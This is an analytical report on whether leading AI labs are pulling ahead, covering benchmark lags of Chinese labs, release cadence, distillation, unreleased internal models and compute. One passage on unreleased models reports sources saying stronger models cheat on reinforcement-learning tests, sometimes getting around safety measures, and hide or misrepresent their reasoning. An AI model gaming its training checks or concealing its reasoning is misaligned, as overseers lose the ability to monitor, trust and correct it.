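DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, scored 139.7 on the index when it was released on January 20, 2025. The first model with a higher score was OpenAI's o1, released 34 days (1.1 months) earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on July 16, 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score 133 days (4.4 months) earlier.

The lag estimate for R1 is more certain than the one for Kimi K3, because o1 is still the first model to score higher wherever R1's score falls in its 90% interval. Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months.

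The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out a problem with this kind of measurement. Frontier scores rise in steps, so one can count from the nearest frontier model above the follower, which understates the lag, or from the nearest one below, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines, while acknowledging that they can hide a real change in pace and so might be unfair to Kimi K3. The three methods give these lags in months:

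| Starting date | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the first better model | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Release of the last frontier model it had beaten | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Date when Epoch's trend line reached its score | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Kimi K3 was further behind than R1 on every method, but by only one month on the second and about three months on the others. The second method also seems to explain why Epoch's shortest lag for China is four months, even though R1 came out only a month after o1.

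R1 is an unrepresentative starting point because it trailed the leaders by less time than any other Chinese release. The next table lists some of the Chinese models that set a national record. Each lag is counted from the release of the first model that scored higher. The scores come from Epoch AI's index as of September 1, 2026.

| Release | Model | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
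| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

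The lag grew from one month to more than seven during 2025, then fell to between four and six months in 2026. Lead amplification predicts the reverse order. Coding agents were too weak to explain the growth in 2025, and the lag shrank in the first months when these agents could have affected published scores.

By mid-August 2026 it was hard to say who belonged to the leading group besides Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within about two points of one another and some five to seven points behind Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, marginally above Google's best score of 157.1. Google then moved ahead of the other five in the autumn with Gemini 4.

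### Meta and xAI

xAI came closest to the frontier in July 2025 and then slipped. Meta fell much further behind and came back.

| Release | Model | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
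| April 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| February 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.20 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| July 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.5 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| August 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

xAI is the best case for a leading group that pulls away. Its lag at release doubled between February and August 2026, just when better agents should have begun to help OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Grok 4.6 came out five weeks after Grok 4.5 and recovered more than two points, so the trend rests on very few releases.

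Meta is the best evidence against the idea that falling behind in AI assistance makes a lab fall further behind. For a year after Llama 4 Maverick, Meta had nothing better on the index, and by early April 2026 it trailed the frontier by 25 points and almost 19 months. Muse Spark then gained nearly 20 points in one release and brought Meta within five months of the frontier. That recovery should have been very hard if the idea were right. However, Meta abandoned open weights for this model and offered it only through an API, which left the open-weight frontier largely to Chinese labs.

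### Votes and percentages

Other measures show that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, based that figure on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on AI answers. The gaps among Arena's top models had also narrowed in general. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) similarly describes the gap between the two countries as largely closed.

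At the end of that March, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index, Qwen 3.6 Plus, trailed the best American model by 9.2 points and almost eight months. By the rule that five points double the time horizon, the American model could handle tasks about three and a half times as long.

Both results can be correct. On Arena, a person sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that a model rated d points above another should win this share of the votes:

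share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so the American model wins 56% of the time. The percentage has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any predicted vote, but it would reduce the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are presumably differences between test scores, so it is hard to judge how much the gap has narrowed.

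A win rate of 56% is also compatible with a large difference in ability. Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so people vote on tone, length or layout. When the question is hard, voters may not know which answer is right. They also don't usually watch a model work for hours on a software project, where the strongest models differ most and where an advantage would matter for AI research.

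Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap narrowed partly because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of an agentic coding ranking. On Epoch's index, however, the American lead grew slightly in June because Anthropic released Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, less than Qwen3.7-Max had scored in May.

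If coding skill matters most for automated research, the coding ranking may be more relevant than the general one. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" overall but stay close in coding, where training data is public on GitHub and a computer can check the results. The AI models that trailing developers use as research assistants might then be better at that work than their general scores suggest.

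However, *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see or train on, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. As in the table of Chinese releases, the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards. The measured gap also depends on the choice of index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index, using Epoch's scores instead. The original chart showed the open-weight lag collapsing at the end, but the new one looked quite different.

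### A new race in each era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because the best scores soon approach the maximum. It therefore divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and tests the models of each era on that era's benchmarks. The first era's benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, arithmetic problems and tasks that involve writing a single function.

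They find that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. In each era, a frontier lab takes the lead with a new kind of model, then other labs work out how to build one and catch up. Open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. If AI-assisted research were helping the leaders widen their lead, catching up should have taken longer in the agentic era.

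Epoch's scores only partly support this. The first open-weight model to beat the original GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, 16 months later. DeepSeek-R1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview after just over four months. If the agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which scaling01 considers a possible turning point, Kimi K2.6 caught up after nearly five months. Catching up became much faster between the first era and the second, but not between the second and the third. Three eras also give only two comparisons, and the results depend on which model one picks to start each era.

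A more basic limitation is that the first model of an era is a fixed target, so an open model can match it quickly while the current leader moves further ahead. When Kimi K2.6 beat Opus 4.5 in April 2026, the best closed model was already 7.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. The cycle indicates how long a new method stays exclusive, but the lead could grow even as other developers match old models ever faster.

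Cloutier and colleagues also doubt that R1 was as important as its scores suggest. They write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. On that view, Chinese labs were closer to the leaders in 2026 than when R1 came out, although their lag on the index was longer.

### How much distillation explains

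Followers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can keep using it.

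Distillation works against lead amplification because a better leading model is also a better teacher, so followers gain part of each advance. But they gain it only after the leading model exists, and distillation can't reproduce all of that model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

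Three US security agencies made the strongest accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development times. The alleged methods include proxy services that hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and techniques for extracting a model's reasoning. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 and R1.

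China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 9. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies use too, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private at a July meeting in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific.

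Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have gained ground. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms, data and model design were equally important.

The billions of tokens allegedly used for distillation are far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain a leading model, so distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. That is still a lot of data for post-training, where the Shanghai team used only 10,750 examples. Distillation could therefore explain how a lab with a good base model quickly acquires a rival's reasoning or coding skills, but not how it got the base model.

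The timing also fits poorly with distillation as the main explanation. If Chinese labs have distilled American models since 2024, they could do so throughout 2025, when their lag grew, and in early 2026, when it shrank. Distillation might still explain both changes if its scale or effectiveness varied a lot, but nobody has published data on that.

### Autumn 2026

In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the US and China at around 3%, the lowest on record. Chinese developers' prospects then worsened quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation and the US set new limits on overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these measures were delaying major releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s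 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. This would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new Kimi model were still 4.4 months behind at release. With six months between releases, the lag would average 7.4 months and reach 10.4 just before each new model. With 12 months between releases, it would average 10.4 months and reach 16.4. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other labs release models in between.

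A longer Chinese lag in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that AI-assisted research is widening the leaders' advantage. It would also not settle the argument about distillation, because the new defences against it arrived at the same time as the new restrictions on computing.

In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was about 14 points ahead of Kimi K3, after a rough correction for Epoch's recalculated scores. That was nearly three times the gap in July. But Kimi K3 was almost four months old by then, so the fair comparison is with the best Chinese model available in November. That gap may have been considerably smaller.

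The jump resembles those that began earlier cycles, in which one lab gained many points at once and others caught up within months. If lags stay as they were in 2026, a Chinese lab should match Fable 5.2 by about April 2027.

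## Release dates and unreleased models

If AI assistance speeds up a lab's research, the lab should finish new models sooner or improve each one by more. Release dates are public, but they are an imperfect measure of research speed because companies choose what to call a model, when to release it and whether to release it at all.

### How often each lab beat its own best model

Between January and July 2026, OpenAI released 11 models that appear in Epoch AI's data, including small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Counting all of them would say more about the size of OpenAI's catalogue than about its research. A stricter rule is to count a release only if it beat everything the same lab had already released on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the models that pass, with the two Chinese labs listed up to mid-August 2026:

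| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (April), GPT-4o, GPT-4o (August), o1-mini, o1 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
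| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May), 1.5 Pro (September), 2.0 Flash | 2.0 Flash Thinking, 2.5 Pro (March), 2.5 Pro (June), 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash, 4 Argon |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 3.6 Plus, 3.7-Max, 3.8 Max |
| DeepSeek | V2, V3 | R1, R1 (May), V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | V4-Pro, V4 Flash (July), V4 Pro (August) |

The next table gives the median number of days between these releases and the average number of points each one added. It stops at August 13, 2026, because later scores come from different versions of the index.

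| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61 days, 3.8 points | 61 days, 2.5 points | 49 days, 2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 118 days, 3.9 points | 75 days, 3.1 points | 56 days, 3.1 points |
| Google | 106 days, 4.0 points | 68 days, 4.5 points | 134 days, 2.0 points |
| Alibaba | 104 days, 3.7 points | 93 days, 5.2 points | 62 days, 2.9 points |
| DeepSeek | 233 days, 8.5 points | 94 days, 3.3 points | 98 days, 2.9 points |

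Each figure rests on five intervals at most, and the 2024 figures for the Chinese labs rest on one.

Anthropic fits the prediction best. Its median interval between releases fell by a quarter from 2025 to 2026, while the average gain per release stayed the same. But the shorter interval depends on Claude Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and belongs to a different family of models. Without Fable 5, the 2026 median is 70 days and the average gain is 2.6 points, both close to the 2025 figures.

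Alibaba's median interval between releases fell by a third over the same period, so the leaders were not the only labs with shorter intervals. However, one of Alibaba's intervals, before Qwen 3.5 Plus, lasted almost seven months. Google's median interval doubled.

The autumn releases don't change the results much. OpenAI's next two records took 133 and 75 days, which brings its median for all of 2026 to 56 days, close to its median of 61 days for the previous two years. Anthropic raised its best score three more times between June 9 and November 9, or about every 51 days.

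### What counts as a release

OpenAI's release pace looks steady only if three very small updates are counted. o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each raised the company's best score by less than half a point. Without them, OpenAI's median interval between releases was 96 days in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 56 in 2026, and its releases seem to have become twice as frequent just after its engineers switched to coding agents.

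Even that wouldn't show faster research. OpenAI released models about twice as often in the first part of 2026 as in 2025, but under the same rule, the average gain per release fell from 4.1 points to 2.2.

Version numbers are no better as a guide, since the company picks them. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the name suggests a new generation. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name suggests a smaller update, then gained five points on Artificial Analysis' index. Epoch's index did show a four-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, by Lee's figures, so the new number wasn't necessarily just marketing.

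Labs also release numbered versions more often than new base models. OpenAI's last two big pretraining efforts were five or six months apart, by gw's estimate. The company released GPT-5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2 from April to November. Some of these probably came from further post-training of an existing base model, which takes less time than training a new one.

Frequent releases can also make a lab look as if it is catching up. Suppose a lab improves steadily at 14 points a year and starts releasing every 60 days instead of every 120. Its best public model is then 30 days old on average instead of 60, which gives its average public score a one-time increase of about 1.2 points even though its research is no faster.

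Epoch AI avoids most of this problem when it measures the pace of the frontier. It fits its trend only to models that were the best in the world when they were released, so minor updates from a lab that is behind don't count. It also uses each model's score on its release date, so the age of the best public model between releases doesn't affect the slope. When nostalgebraist tracked each lab's own best scores in a similar way, there were far fewer models to include, so the data were noisy.

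### The summer of 2026

Release dates became even harder to interpret in June 2026, when the US government began to influence them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and stage its rollout. A similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Limited access to Mythos 5 resumed after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress.

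Labs couldn't easily plan for the government's wish to review models before public release. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) described growing confusion about it in the industry. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.6 to July 9, so the delay probably lasted weeks.

In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model's development specifically because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

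By then people had noticed a lull. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it on August 19 to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them. Siegler also mentioned less noble explanations. The labs might have wanted to rein in their spending before going public, or to make things harder for newcomers, or they might have run out of computing power.

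After Fable 5 came out on June 9, no released model set a new record on Epoch's index until Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, both of which were out by September 3. This lull of at most 86 days was longer than the median wait for a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, which was 52 days, but shorter than the 104 days between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The summer was unusual because only the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not improve their best scores. Between June 9 and mid-August, Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each raised theirs by 2.5 to 6.3 points. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Opus 5, but neither model beat its lab's previous best.

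Mid-August was a bad time to judge whether the leaders were pulling away, because the best public score was then about two points below Epoch's trend line. The best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind the leaders at the end of 2025 and 5.2 points behind in August. If the leaders had stayed on the trend line, it would have been 7.1 points behind in August. The gap would still have narrowed, but by 1.5 points instead of 3.4.

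The time lag is less sensitive to the lull. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months is measured from OpenAI's March release of GPT-5.4 Pro, so any models that OpenAI or Anthropic delayed in July could not change it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Unreleased models make leads harder to measure than odd release dates do, because a lab can be well ahead without its lead appearing in public scores. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but gave to only about 50 technology companies, saying it was too dangerous to release publicly. According to the newsletter AI For All, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown bugs in major operating systems and browsers, some of them decades old. It could also combine several weaknesses into a working attack without human help.

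Anthropic's internal index showed its models improving faster, but the size of the increase depends on where the trend is assumed to bend. If it bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than four times as fast. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure depends almost entirely on that one model.

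Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several reasons to doubt an acceleration. One model barely changes the best estimate of a trend and may be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so it may just have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which brings future gains forward but can't continue at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back near the old trend.

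Todd's doubts look weaker now than they did in the spring, because Anthropic's later models kept climbing steeply.

But if Anthropic's account is right, a real acceleration in April would not have been evidence of lead amplification. The company interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were secret. Using Mythos in Anthropic's research could still have sped up later progress.

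### How long Mythos stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Mythos Preview, and it matched that model on some tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ranked GPT-5.5 as the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. It seemed about as capable as Mythos at this kind of attack, or slightly worse.

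OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and tried to restrict only its dangerous uses. Until then, Anthropic had held a clear public lead for a couple of weeks in capabilities it considered too dangerous to share. After the release, anyone could buy access to similar ones.

The 16 days are the time between the two announcements, so they don't establish when each lab first had the ability. Anthropic's staff were already answering a survey about Mythos Preview in March. OpenAI's staff had presumably also been using GPT-5.5 before its release, but it is unknown for how long.

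It is harder to say how long Mythos stayed ahead in general capability. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and Mythos Preview is missing from its September data. In Anthropic's internal figures, Mythos Preview is about five points above Opus 4.7, which scored 155.9 on the public index. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, Mythos would have scored roughly 160 or 161.

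In late April, OpenAI's public lead over Anthropic was 5.8 points, its largest since early 2025, but only about one point with Mythos included. For the 16 days before GPT-5.5, Anthropic was probably ahead by two points, though it trailed by nearly three on public scores. Anyone testing lead amplification on public models in April would probably have picked the wrong leader before GPT-5.5 and greatly overstated OpenAI's lead after it.

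### What the labs kept inside

In August, Anthropic described another model that, like Mythos Preview, outsiders couldn't use. It said this unreleased "Model 2" did noticeably better on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work, alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use.

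An unreleased model can be useful to a lab without being far ahead of its public ones. On METR's chart of Anthropic's scores, Model 2 and another internal model each have the same date as a public model. dprkay measured the difference in scores within each pair at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. dprkay took each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model.

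OpenAI probably used Astra internally for some weeks before releasing it, if Willison is right about why researchers' use of agents jumped over the summer. OpenAI's loss record also includes a newer, unreleased model.

By November the difference may have become much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both labs had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

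The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The strongest models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

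"Far more powerful" is a vague description from anonymous sources, with no score to support it. Companies also benefit when people think their secret models are extraordinary. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls the government's restrictions great marketing for the labs, since a product once too dangerous to sell becomes very attractive when it goes on sale.

Still, many of Mills's sources were criticising their own employers, which makes it less likely that they were trying to promote them. Some other evidence doesn't depend on these sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results show that the internal models are very strong at mathematics, but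 not how many months ahead of the public models they are.

### Which way the public gaps are wrong

The effect of hidden models on a gap depends on how long each lab waits before releasing what it has. If both labs improve at v points a year, and the leader and follower hold their models back for d₁ and d₂ years, then

true gap = public gap + v × (d₁ − d₂)

If the leading lab and the follower wait equally long to release their models, the gap between their public models is accurate. If the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the public gap understates the lead by 2.3 points when models improve by 14 points a year, and by 4.7 points when they improve by 28.

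The bias almost certainly makes the gap between the two leaders and everyone else look too small. Vetting and safety concerns delay the strongest models most, and the US government can't delay a release in China. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview about three months before the company released Fable 5 to the public, while Astra's delay was probably shorter. If Chinese labs release their models without delay, delays of one to three months for the leaders would hide about 1 to 3.5 points of their advantage at the old pace, and up to 7 points at twice that pace.

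Public scores can bias a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic in either direction. They understated Anthropic's strength in April and OpenAI's in August. By November both companies had stronger unreleased models, and outsiders have no good way to tell whose was better.

A change in these delays distorts the test more than a constant delay would. Suppose a follower is always four months behind, and the leader begins to hold its models back for three months. The public lag falls to one month, and the follower appears to have caught up, although neither lab's research has changed. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when the labs had more reasons to hold models back than in earlier years. The public record of that year is therefore biased against finding lead amplification.

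The bias also ends abruptly, because several months of progress appear at once when a lab releases a model it has been holding back. This could explain part of Fable 5.2's five-point lead in November and part of Google's sudden recovery with Gemini 4.

Up to the summer, none of this looks large enough to overturn the public results. A hidden advantage of two or three points would make the Chinese gap in August about as wide as at the end of 2025, but not clearly wider. The autumn is much less certain. If the labs keep their best models for their own researchers, released models will no longer show who is ahead inside the labs, where amplification would happen. A better comparison would date each model by when the lab's employees got access to it, as METR did at Anthropic, and would need the same dates from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers.

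## Compute, revenue and staff as rival causes

A lab may be ahead because its AI does more of the research, but it may also have more chips, money or people, so the size of its lead alone doesn't show what caused it. Computing power is the most obvious of these rival causes and the easiest to compare across labs.

### Which labs had the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

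| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals are wide because labs rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the estimates often start from a lab's electrical power or spending and involve some guesswork. DeepMind's figure is especially uncertain because Google rents many of its chips to other companies and uses others for its own products. Google may have more chips than any other company on the list, but it isn't clear that DeepMind has more than any other lab. If the errors are independent,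 there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind, and about an 80% chance that DeepMind had more than Anthropic.

At the end of 2025, the top three labs ranked in the same order on chips as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Six months later, Anthropic was first on the index, and Google trailed it by 7.9 points.

A rough calculation shows that chips can explain little of that gap. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If other leading labs have kept the same pace, and if half of the frontier's 14 points a year comes from computing power, as *AI 2027* assumes, then four times the chips are worth about 7 points. DeepMind had a third more chips than Anthropic, which should have put it 1.4 points ahead. Anthropic would have needed nearly five times as many chips as DeepMind for chips alone to explain the gap in June. Even if all progress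 came from chips, it would have needed more than twice as many.

Chips don't explain Meta's position either. Meta probably had more of them than xAI, yet its best model at the end of 2025 was much weaker. Its chips may help explain how it recovered so quickly in April 2026, since a lab with a million H100-equivalents has enough compute to start again.

Chips are a more plausible cause for xAI, whose lag at release doubled between February and August 2026. It had the fewest chips of the five labs, and in deals made between May and October, its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to supply its rival Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion worth of computing power through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The first of these deals came too late to do much harm to the Grok model xAI released in July, but the deals could hold back later models.

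### Research budgets

According to leaked accounts reported by TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its total revenue in each year. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of the companies that rent chips to OpenAI, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. Anthropic's total revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. Anthropic still caught up by June, despite OpenAI's much larger budget.

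Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs then rose to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment profile based largely on the company's stock market filing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If chips had grown in line with spending, Anthropic's faster growth would account for a gain of just under 2 points a year on OpenAI. Anthropic gained about 6 points in the first half of 2026 alone.

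Even 2 points is probably too high, because Anthropic paid extra for some of its compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

Fast growth in computing capacity is also not new. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the earlier pace of progress already reflects growth like this. Computing capacity could explain a speed-up only if it began growing faster than before, and METR found that faster growth in capacity did not cause Anthropic's speed-up.

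### When a better product pays for more chips

A lab with a better coding agent can both use it for research and sell it. Customers pay for the agent, the lab spends the money on chips, and the chips help it train a better model, which attracts more customers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. It is a commercial version of lead amplification, and it would work even if AI did no research.

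A lead that comes from extra revenue is easy to confuse with one that comes from AI-assisted research. Suppose two labs each gain 14 points a year on a benchmark, half from quadrupling their chips and half from better algorithms. If one lab has a better coding product and the extra sales let it multiply its chips by six instead of four, it gains about 2 points on its rival that year. It would gain the same 2 points if its AI agents instead made its algorithms improve 29% faster. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. That requires knowing how many chips each lab used, because only better research increases the progress a lab makes with the same chips.

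A lab uses its models for research and sells them at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The same Claude models write its code and bring in its revenue. If the lab with the best coding agent goes on to improve fastest, either its own use of the agent or the revenue from selling it could be responsible.

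Anthropic's internal scores began to climb faster in October 2025. In the previous quarter, its revenue was $1.4 billion, while OpenAI's was roughly $3.4 billion. Anthropic didn't overtake OpenAI in quarterly revenue until the second quarter of 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. A revenue advantage therefore can't have started Anthropic's acceleration, though revenue may have helped sustain it.

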